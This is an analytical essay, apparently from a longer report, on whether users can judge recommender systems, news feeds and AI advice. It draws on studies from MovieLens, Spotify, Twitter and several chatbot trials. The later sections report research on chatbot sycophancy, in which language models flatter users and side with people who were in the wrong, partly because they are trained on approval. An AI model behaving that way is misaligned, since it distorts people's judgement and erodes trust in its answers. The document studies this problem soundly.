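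After researchers switched the jams, many shoppers explained why they preferred the one they had just turned down. This is a problem for any regulator who wants to learn from users' explanations of why they like a service. It is less clearly a problem for the claim about taste. If someone enjoys the rejected jam as much as the chosen one, nothing has gone wrong by the standard of their own reaction. The shoppers had also tasted both jams and might have been nearly indifferent between them. The study shows that a preference between two acceptable options can be too weak to last a minute, but it doesn't show that people would eat a jam they found disgusting.

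Later work suggests that people can do better with help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. When an expert interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had made a choice, which happened for only some choices, they detected 80% of the switches. People don't usually have this help when they listen to a playlist, so the jam stall is probably closer to everyday conditions.

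### Letting users choose their recommender

The experiments so far tested judgements of single items. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), tested something closer to what market accountability requires, which is choosing between systems. When MovieLens launched a new version of its site in November 2014, it assigned each returning user to one of three algorithms at random and told them that they could switch at any time. There were four algorithms to choose from, and the site gave them names from role-playing games:

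- The Peasant used average ratings, and the site described it as "non-personalized".
- The Bard recommended films on the basis of groups of films that the user had picked. Nobody started with it.
- The Warrior looked for films whose ratings resembled those of films the user had rated highly. The old site had used this method.
- The Wizard used matrix factorisation, which infers a set of hidden features from everyone's ratings and predicts how well a film's features match a user's taste.

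Users could switch freely, and the change took effect at once. By the end of March 2015, 748 of the 3,005 users (24.9%) had switched at least once. Of those, 539 (18% of all users) ended up with a different algorithm from the one they started with. The Wizard was the most popular final choice, with the Warrior a close second and the Peasant and the Bard far behind.

The users who tried several algorithms seem to have had real preferences. The share who settled on each of the four was similar whichever one they started with, so they weren't just sticking with what they had. But some of these preferences may have been based on the labels. People knew that the Peasant was not personalised, and may have rejected it for that reason without finding its recommendations any worse.

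The choice between the Warrior and the Wizard is a better test, because the site described both as "based on ratings". The counts of the most common switching sequences include 126 users who started with one of these two and tried only the other, going back at most once. Of these, 73 ended with the Wizard and 53 with the Warrior. If each user had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 9% of the time. The users may have had strong preferences that happened to differ, or hardly any preference at all. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it had no independent measure of which algorithm was better for each user.

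Users also decided quickly. Half of those who switched algorithms first did so within ten minutes, and half had made their last switch within 18 hours. Within a session, the typical user looked at one page between switches. A page showed 24 films, enough for users to notice a list full of films they hate, but far too few to detect a modest difference in quality. Ekstrand and colleagues couldn't predict a user's final choice of algorithm from the accuracy, variety or popularity of each algorithm's recommendations to that user, beyond the fact that users in general favored the Wizard.

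People's judgements may also change as they use a system. In an earlier experiment, reported in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014), users compared lists of ten films directly. They were less satisfied with lists that contained more unfamiliar films, and showed no measurable preference between the two methods that later became the Warrior and the Wizard. On the live site, the most popular algorithm recommended the least well-known films. The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar films put people off at first but may become an advantage once people have some experience with the system. If so, someone making a quick comparison can prefer the service they would like less after a month.

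Three quarters of the users never switched, although the site had told them about the option. Among these users, the algorithm they started with had no detectable effect on whether they kept using the site, even when it was the unpersonalised Peasant. The comparison is imperfect, because those who disliked the Peasant most had probably already switched.

### The song that never plays

Even a perfect judge of taste, whose reactions are stable and unaffected by predictions, can reject the bad items a system shows them but can't tell when it leaves out good ones. Engineers measure these two kinds of failure separately. Precision is the share of recommended items that are good, and recall is the share of all good items that the system recommends. Users can estimate precision from experience, but to estimate recall they would have to know the rest of the catalogue.

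For each MovieLens user, Ekstrand and colleagues compared the top 24 films from three algorithms, the Peasant, the Warrior and the Wizard. The three lists together contained about 54 different films on average. A user who looked only at the first page from one algorithm missed about 30 films that at least one of the other two would have shown there. Some of these may have been better than anything on the page, but the user could not have known that from the page alone.

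The problem is larger in music streaming, where the catalogue contains millions of recordings and the service often chooses what to play next. Hesmondhalgh (2025), in *Subjectivity, culture and the datafication of music*, describes Robert Prey's comparison of how two services make this choice. Pandora had people label recordings by many musical qualities and looked for recordings with similar labels. Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist relied on collaborative filtering, which uses the listening habits of people with similar tastes. A listener who enjoys a song can't tell from the song which method found it, or which songs the other method would have found.

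Listeners also can't tell from hearing a song whether somebody paid to promote it. In 2020 Spotify announced a programme called Discovery Mode, in which labels and artists choose songs to promote. The software becomes more likely to play those songs in some personalised sessions, and the labels accept a lower royalty for those plays. Listeners can still skip any song they dislike, so a promoted song has to be at least tolerable. But suppose a listener would rate a promoted song seven out of ten, and it replaces an unknown song they would have rated nine. They have no reason to complain, because they heard a good song and don't know about the better one.

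It is hard to say how much this matters to listeners, or how much of it they notice. Hesmondhalgh argues that two of the leading critics of music streaming, Prey and Eric Drott, tell us little about people's experiences. Drott, for example, claims that streaming services encourage listeners to see their lives as a series of moments that each need the right song. He bases this largely on the services' marketing and technology, which show how a company would like people to listen. Hesmondhalgh thinks the gulf between that and how people actually listen may be "immense". The same criticism applies to a company's claim that its listeners are well served. The company can't show this merely by pointing out that they keep listening, since a song may play to the end because the listener is in the shower.

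Other people's recommendations could fill part of the gap, because somebody else has probably heard the song that never plays. But a "like" reflects both the quality of a song and the taste of the person who liked it. *A Theory of "Likes"* (Benkert and Schmutzler, 2025) models this with products that have two qualities, each either high or low. For a song, these might be melody and lyrics. A listener puts weight w on the melody and 1 − w on the lyrics, so a song is worth 1 to everybody if both are good, 0 if neither is, and w if only the melody is. People press "like" if a song is worth at least some threshold R to them.

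Suppose 30% of songs have both qualities, 50% have one and 20% have neither, and the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If R is 0.25, three quarters of listeners like any given song with one quality. A random listener then has a 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 67.5% chance of liking a random song, and 44% of all likes go to songs with both qualities. If R is 0.75, only a quarter of listeners like any given song with one quality, so the chance of a like falls to 42.5%, but the share of likes that go to songs with both qualities rises to 71%.

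Under these assumptions, the strict threshold is better for listeners because each like gives them more information. A platform that wants as many people as possible to follow its recommendations prefers the lenient one. Platforms can influence the threshold through what they tell users. Uber, for instance, tells passengers that five stars means the ride went without issues. In the model, both sides prefer a lenient threshold when bad products are more common than good ones and tastes are evenly balanced. But a user who sees only the likes can't tell whether their interests conflict with the platform's.

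The claim about taste therefore holds much better for items than for systems. A person can reject a song they hate after one hearing, and strong dislikes are among the most stable reactions people have. Ranking two services takes hundreds of hearings and knowledge of songs that perhaps neither service has played. So a provider that fears losing customers has good reason to avoid songs that annoy them, but much less reason to look for songs they would love.

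## Complex goals: when people cannot say what good performance would be

Somebody who opens a news feed sees every post in it and knows at once which ones they enjoy, but may have no idea whether the feed is good. To judge it as a source of news, they have to decide somehow how much bad news it should contain, how many posts should come from people they disagree with, and whether popular posts should come before recent ones. A customer can reject a jumper without answering any questions like these.

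Krafft and colleagues contrast matters of taste with complex goals, which involve two difficulties. A goal is hard to determine if people don't know what they want, like a reader who can't decide whether they would rather be well informed or less anxious. It is hard to operationalise if people know what they want but can't turn it into something they can measure or set. For example, a reader may be certain that they want to be well informed but not know how to measure whether they are. Counting the articles they read won't work, because they could read thirty about one scandal and learn very little.

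Whether a system has a complex goal depends on what the person wants from it. People can judge a feed by taste when they open it to look at dogs, but not when they open it to follow an election. The problem also affects professionals. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) cites Baker's finding that different legal databases can return considerably different cases for the same search. A lawyer can read every case a database returns, but may have no settled idea of relevance to compare with the definition its designers chose.

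Krafft and colleagues put the filtering of a large social network in class 2, along with the selection of job applicants, mainly because the filtering could harm public debate and democracy. This risk would be a reason for scrutiny even if all users could judge their own feeds perfectly, because none of them can see what the system shows everyone else.

### Paying for what one can measure

The idea of goals that are hard to determine and operationalise comes from research on pay. Krafft and colleagues cite Osterloh and Frey (2002), who argue in the chapter *Does pay for performance really motivate employees?* that bonuses can make people lose interest in the work itself. In complex and novel tasks, money tends to produce "stereotyped repetition", and measuring performance often does harm. Osterloh and Frey think such tasks need people who value the work for its own sake, though bonuses are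 enough for some other work. Osterloh, Frey and Homberg (2013) argue in *Organizational Control Systems and Pay-for-Performance in the Public Service* that the harm is greater in public service than in private firms. Their alternatives to performance pay include awards and careful selection and socialisation of staff, which resembles how Ouchi's research laboratory chooses its scientists.

Only part of this applies to software, since a ranking algorithm has no interest in its work that a bonus could destroy. But the problem with measurement doesn't depend on a loss of interest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a mathematical study of agents with several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Incentive pay makes such agents work harder, but also directs their attention towards whatever the employer measures.

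Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the opponents could be right to prefer a fixed salary, even though test scores are objective and teachers respond to bonuses.

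A small example shows why. Suppose that a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they divide their time. They spend t1 hours preparing pupils for tests and t2 hours teaching them to think for themselves. The value of their teaching is

B = √t1 + √t2

so the first few hours of either activity do the most good. On a fixed salary the teacher does what the school asks and spends 20 hours on each, which gives B = √20 + √20, or about 8.9.

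The school now introduces a bonus for test results. An hour of either activity is equally tiring, but only test preparation earns the bonus, so the teacher spends all their time on it. If the bonus also leads them to work 50 hours instead of 40, B = √50, or about 7.1. The pupils get about a fifth less, even though the teacher works a quarter more. But the part the school can measure has risen from 4.5 to 7.1, so the school may well conclude that the bonus worked. The teacher would have to spend 80 hours a week on test preparation to make up for what the pupils have lost.

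Real teachers usually care about their pupils and wouldn't abandon everything the tests leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general result is also less extreme, saying that the incentive for an easily measured task should be weaker when the other tasks competing for an agent's attention are harder to measure.

A feed has only a few places at the top, so each post that takes one pushes another down. If engineers train the ranking algorithm to maximise clicks, posts that people would value but not click on lose their places. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, such as sharing a post, replying to it, or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Firms often add metrics in a similar way when a bonus distorts their employees'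 work, according to IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*. This helps if the new metrics cover what the old ones missed, but Twitter's ten measures still leave out whether the reader is better informed.

Chronological order is probably the closest thing a feed has to a fixed salary, because it gives no post an advantage for attracting clicks. It isn't neutral either, because accounts that post more often take up more of the feed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A platform could similarly offer separate feeds for entertainment and news. Users could then judge the entertainment feed by taste, but they would still have no standard for judging the news feed.

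Better measures can reduce the problem but not remove it. Hildebrandt (2022) argues in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* that computers can only work with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, and that no proxy is identical to what it stands for. Hildebrandt adds that recommender systems help produce the preferences they infer. If so, a reader who has used a feed for years may judge it by a standard they partly acquired from it.

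### Chips, salad and the length of a visit

Most platforms try to infer what people want from what they do. Economists call this revealed preference, as opposed to stated preference, which is what people say they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad, the host could refill it with much more confidence.

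Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model describes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misunderstanding them. Each user has an impulsive side, which goes on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it, and a considered side, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the feed at all. The researchers treat the considered side's wishes as what the user really wants.

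The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that a post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the considered side wants another one.
- p is the probability that a post tempts the impulsive side to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

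The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which have no value to the considered side but still take up time. For a user who chooses to open the feed, this gives

Average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and the platform tries two changes to its feed. One makes posts hold the considered side's interest for longer, and the other makes them more tempting.

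| Feed | q | p | Posts the user wants | Further posts | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Both changes double the length of a visit, but the first doubles its value to the user and the second halves that value. The platform can't tell which has happened if it only measures how long people stay. If it keeps making posts more tempting until p reaches 8/9, visits grow to 12 posts and their net value falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user stops opening the feed. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, even though it was trying to please its users.

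In this model, posts that appeal to people's impulsive side may also be more valuable to their considered side. When they are, a moderate increase in moreishness can make people better off, so a regulator couldn't assume that long visits are a sign of harm.

Users in this model can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, and they stay away if that value is negative. Even so, their ability to leave only weakly disciplines the platform. In the example, the value of a visit can fall from 8 to almost zero before the platform loses the user. A rival with a better feed would limit how far the value could fall, but only if users could tell that its feed was better.

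The model also makes the user's problem simpler than it often is. In it, the user's considered side knows exactly what it wants and only fails to control the impulsive side. Someone who regrets spending an hour on celebrity gossip fits this description and can tell that the feed has served them badly. But a user who doesn't know how much bad news they ought to read has no such regret to help them judge the feed.

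### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter users' clicks diverge from what they say they want. They recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order and asked, among other things, what emotions each tweet expressed and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

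The chronological tweets provide the comparison that ordinary users lack. They also help separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices, because somebody who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order. The separation isn't complete, since people may have followed some of those accounts only because the algorithm recommended their tweets.

The table gives the average difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. Positive numbers mean the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

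| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both differences were 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

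Internal experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with chronological order. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm fit users' behaviour better than it fit their stated preferences, especially in politics. This seems right for political tweets, but for tweets in general, users' stated preferences also slightly favoured the algorithm, so their audit doesn't show that people would have been happier overall without it.

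A single user could also learn little about these differences from experience. If the user's preferences match the average, and the standard deviations describe ratings of single tweets, the user would need to rate about 15.7/d² tweets from each feed, where d is the difference between the feeds' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. This assumes the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The user would need to rate about 480 political tweets from each feed to notice that the algorithm chooses them badly, and about 4,400 tweets of all kinds from each to notice that it does slightly better overall. They would also have to record their ratings, which hardly anybody does.

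Milli and colleagues then tried to build a better feed from the users' answers. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier.

But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

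A person can reject every unpleasant tweet from the other side and still want to know what the other side thinks. The survey asked only about single tweets, so people had no way to say what they wanted from the feed as a whole. This is a serious problem for replacing clicks with surveys. People can usually say whether they want a tweet, but a feed built from those answers may be one they wouldn't choose if it were described to them.

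The researchers also tried a variation that broke ties in popularity by ranking tweets without hostility towards the other side higher. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. It worked because the researchers added their own standard, which many readers might agree with but which didn't come from readers' answers.

There are other reasons for caution about the new feed. It could choose only from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to answer questions about tweets they might normally have scrolled past. Finally, their stated preferences may not be their true ones, because people may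 tell researchers that they want what they think they ought to want.

### Letting users set the system

If neither clicks nor surveys reveal what people want from a feed, a platform could let them adjust it themselves, perhaps with sliders for how recent, popular, negative or politically diverse the posts should be. People already try to steer feeds indirectly by "training" them, and *The Principal–Agent Problem in User–Algorithm Interactions* uses simulations to examine this behaviour on short-video apps such as TikTok. Sliders are more direct, and they let people override their impulsive clicks with a considered choice.

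König, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper containing the claim about taste, argues that such controls burden users. To use them well, people must work out what good performance means to them and express it in terms the system can process. They are unlikely to know this in advance, so they will try different settings and see which feel right. König compares this to "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves".

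Leaving the settings alone doesn't avoid the choice, because the default settings also strike some balance between goals. König illustrates this with research by Kocielnik and colleagues on a scheduling assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails. The assistant can overlook a request, or it can raise a false alarm about an email that doesn't contain one. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

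Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 emails contain a meeting request. With one setting, the assistant misses 10 requests and raises 40 false alarms. With another, it misses 40 requests and raises 10 false alarms. Both settings produce 50 errors and are 95% accurate, so the user can't choose between them by accuracy. They have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed request. If their answer is five, the first setting's errors are as bad as 10 × 5 + 40 = 90 false alarms, and the second's are as bad as 40 × 5 + 10 = 210.

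Most people could probably give a rough answer to this question, because they know what it is like to miss a meeting and to delete a useless notification. Experience with the assistant may still mislead them, because they see every false alarm but may learn of a missed request only if somebody asks why they weren't at the meeting. A user who adjusts the setting until the annoyance stops could miss more meetings without knowing it.

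News feeds are much harder to set. Setting one means balancing more than two things, and it isn't clear what those things have in common. A reader may not know how much extra negativity is worth a 10% increase in political diversity, and reading more of the feed won't necessarily help them decide.

König's second example is a study by Lee and colleagues of a system that distributes food close to its expiry date among non-profit organisations. The people involved helped design the system, which had to share the food fairly while keeping transport manageable. The researchers asked participants to compare pairs of options and give explicit weights to different criteria. A participant could decide, for example, that a district's poverty rate mattered twice as much as travel time.

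These weights can decide who gets the food. Suppose the system scores each organisation from 0 to 1 on poverty and on closeness to the donor. The first scores 0.9 for poverty and 0.2 for closeness, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. If poverty counts twice as much as closeness, the first organisation gets the food, by 2.0 points to 1.9. If poverty counts one and a half times as much, the second gets it, by 1.65 to 1.55. Someone who believes that poverty is "more important" than closeness may never have had to decide whether it is twice as important or one and a half times as important.

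Participants struggled to translate their values into weights, and some felt they were applying their own rules inconsistently. But they also said the exercise helped them reconcile conflicting beliefs, and König accepts that people may arrive at more considered preferences this way. So even if people lack a standard for judging a complex goal when they start, they may develop one as they go along.

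It is harder to know whether the new standard is a good one. The participants may have discovered what they already believed, or they may have settled on a consistent set of numbers because the researchers asked for one. Consistency is an improvement either way, but a person can consistently apply a weight that they would reject if they saw its effects. The study also concerned fairness between organisations, and the participants had to think about other people's interests. A person choosing the settings for their own news feed has less reason to take the same trouble. König suspects that very few people would use such settings to reflect on their values, and warns that some would use them to make their news more one-sided.

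König's deeper worry is that people will learn to see themselves in the system's terms. Fitness trackers, for example, can encourage people to measure themselves against ideals somebody else chose. A reader who keeps adjusting a diversity slider might similarly start to think of open-mindedness as a percentage. The settings would also give the provider new information about its users, whom it already tracks for profit. This second concern is easier to assess, since a regulator could restrict what providers do with the settings. The worry about how people see themselves is plausible, but the food study doesn't establish it. The study shows that people put numbers on their values when researchers asked them to, but not whether they kept thinking that way afterwards.

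König also considers an alternative in which software learns people's values by observing them, so nobody has to fill in any numbers. The bowl of chips example applies here too. If a person often gives in to desires they would rather resist, the software may learn to satisfy those desires more efficiently.

### Predicting a feed and judging it

Sliders are useful only if people understand what they do. A recent experiment suggests that complexity isn't the main obstacle to understanding ranking algorithms, despite their reputation for being too complex. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Without being told how the algorithm worked, participants first saw a feed with some of its highest-ranked posts at the top and some of its lowest-ranked posts at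 the bottom. They then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher, at first with feedback and later without.

Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- The idea behind it comes readily to mind. People expect a feed to favour posts with many likes, but few would think of the time that other users spend looking at a post, which they can't see.
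- It follows a single idea, or several that people naturally group together. An algorithm that combines likes, toxicity and recency fails this condition.
- It applies the idea in the same way as the person would. This often fails for humour, because people disagree about what is funny.

When an algorithm met all three conditions, participants predicted its choices correctly 85% of the time. When it failed at least one, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the predictable algorithms used a large language model to rate writing quality, while one of the unpredictable ones ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. People can therefore predict an algorithm's choices without understanding the software, as long as it follows an idea they already have.

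Participants sometimes made good predictions for the wrong reasons. Only 61% of those with a predictable algorithm described it correctly or nearly so. Many people whose feed ranked posts by likes thought that shares, replies and views also mattered. This mistake hardly affected their predictions, because posts with many likes tend to have many shares too. The mistake could affect predictions more if the provider changed the algorithm so that popular posts no longer did well on all these measures.

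The experiment also made prediction easier than it is in ordinary use. Participants saw low-ranked posts, which a real feed would rarely show them, and they learned the right answers during training. Commercial feeds often combine many signals, some of them invisible, so they are more like the algorithms that participants couldn't predict.

Still, the result is encouraging for user controls. Ranking by severe toxicity was one of the algorithms people could predict, so if a platform offers a slider for it, they can probably learn what moving the slider will do. This makes it partly easier to operationalise a goal, because the software can measure something the user recognises. It doesn't help users determine the goal, because someone who can predict which posts a feed will favour may not know whether those posts are good for them.

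People can also be satisfied with controls that they don't understand at all. König cites a study by Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) as evidence that even placebo controls, which have no effect on the feed, may increase users' satisfaction. Users can enjoy the feeling of being in charge. A provider therefore can't prove that its controls work by showing that people like the feed better after using them. A regulator who required controls but checked only whether users were satisfied might approve controls that have no effect.

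The prediction task is a better test than a satisfaction survey. Researchers could let people move a slider, show them pairs of new posts, and ask which post the feed will now rank higher than it did before. If the slider does nothing, the researchers would find out as soon as they compared the rankings, whereas they might never learn this from a satisfaction survey.

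## Advice and assistance: when good impressions and good results differ

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a severe headache needs a hospital can't yet know whether the advice is good, because that depends on what is wrong with them. This is true even though they know they want to recover and can read the whole reply. If the headache is gone by morning, that doesn't show the advice was good, since the headache might have gone away anyway.

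People who use AI to learn algebra, feel better after a quarrel or finish work sooner have clearer goals than somebody who wants a good news feed. But they also have trouble judging the system, because the outcome comes late or they can't tell how much of it the system caused. They can immediately judge whether a reply is fluent, sounds confident and agrees with them. These impressions are of some use, since an adviser who can't explain a recommendation clearly may not understand it, but a wrong answer can be just as clear and confident as a right one.

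### Training on approval

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on a huge amount of text, then adjust them to be more useful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make this adjustment. Developers collect people's preferences between replies, train a "preference model" to predict them, and use its scores as rewards when training the chatbot. They now often add examples generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

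People who rate a reply before they know the outcome can judge it only on what they notice at the time. A chatbot that reassures a hundred worried patients may get a hundred good ratings, even if three of them are seriously ill. Those three are unlikely to change their ratings when they learn they are ill.

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 language models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

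Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

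| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, second experiment (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

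People preferred the flattering replies, and many didn't recognise them as flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants used terms such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the critical one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

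The experiments with imagined quarrels are better evidence that flattery distorts people's judgement, because the forum's verdict provides a standard, though one that reflects its users' norms. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat every participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it must have condemned some people who had done nothing wrong. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of a harsh critic. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

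The difference in ratings was also modest. If the ratings in the third experiment were roughly bell-shaped, the published margin of error implies about a 59% chance that a random participant with the flattering chatbot rated it higher than a random participant with the critical chatbot rated that one. But even a small average preference can have a large effect in training. If developers reward a chatbot only for high ratings, and nothing in a conversation reveals which users would prefer criticism, the chatbot will get the best average rating by flattering everyone.

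Companies don't train chatbots on ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues, working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested a preference model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited replies they considered "disempowering", such as a verdict on a moral question that users should answer from their own values. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies and used the model to pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. So the model didn't push the chatbot strongly towards such replies, but it didn't correct the chatbot's tendency to give them either.

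### Approval before and after the consequences

Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rate real conversations. They used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

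The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. These ratings don't prove that users liked something harmful. A shy person who asks for the exact wording of a difficult message has handed over a personal decision by this definition, but may be glad they did.

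Conversations in which users had acted against their own values and regretted the consequences got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. By contrast, users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of those who acted on such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

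This pattern suggests that ratings reflect harm only once users recognise it. But the low ratings partly result from the method, because the software often identified bad outcomes from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The researchers also couldn't see regret that came after the conversation ended, or know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

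Researchers have to follow people after the conversation to find out what happens later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did so in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in eight of the nine groups spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The ninth group talked to it about their hobbies.

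Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. People followed advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice.

Participants who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The difference was the same in the hobby group, so it isn't good evidence that the advice worked. Those who followed the advice also had larger gains in well-being, again in both groups. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Someone who took the chatbot's career advice and felt happier two weeks later couldn't know that a chat about gardening would probably have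 improved their mood as much.

At follow-up, the advice groups were on average no better off than the hobby group (estimated difference in well-being −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). They also didn't report being helped more than the hobby group did, so reported and measured benefit agreed at the group level. The trial is therefore weak evidence that people overrate AI advice, but better evidence that a person can't tell from their own improvement whether the advice caused it.

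People's feelings straight after the conversation were also a poor guide. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference disappeared by the follow-up. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to the chatbot. Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge career advice.

People don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But people can assess a justification as they read it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' replies above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness, so it isn't only naive users who like AI advice. But the experts, too, judged its effectiveness from reading it,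 before anyone had tried it.

### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

Medicine is a better test of users' judgement, because doctors can say which answer is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

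When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

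Some of the loss happened because participants left out important symptoms. Two people described the same headache to GPT-4o, along with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had started suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, although the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Neither could have known from their own conversation how much the advice depended on that one detail.

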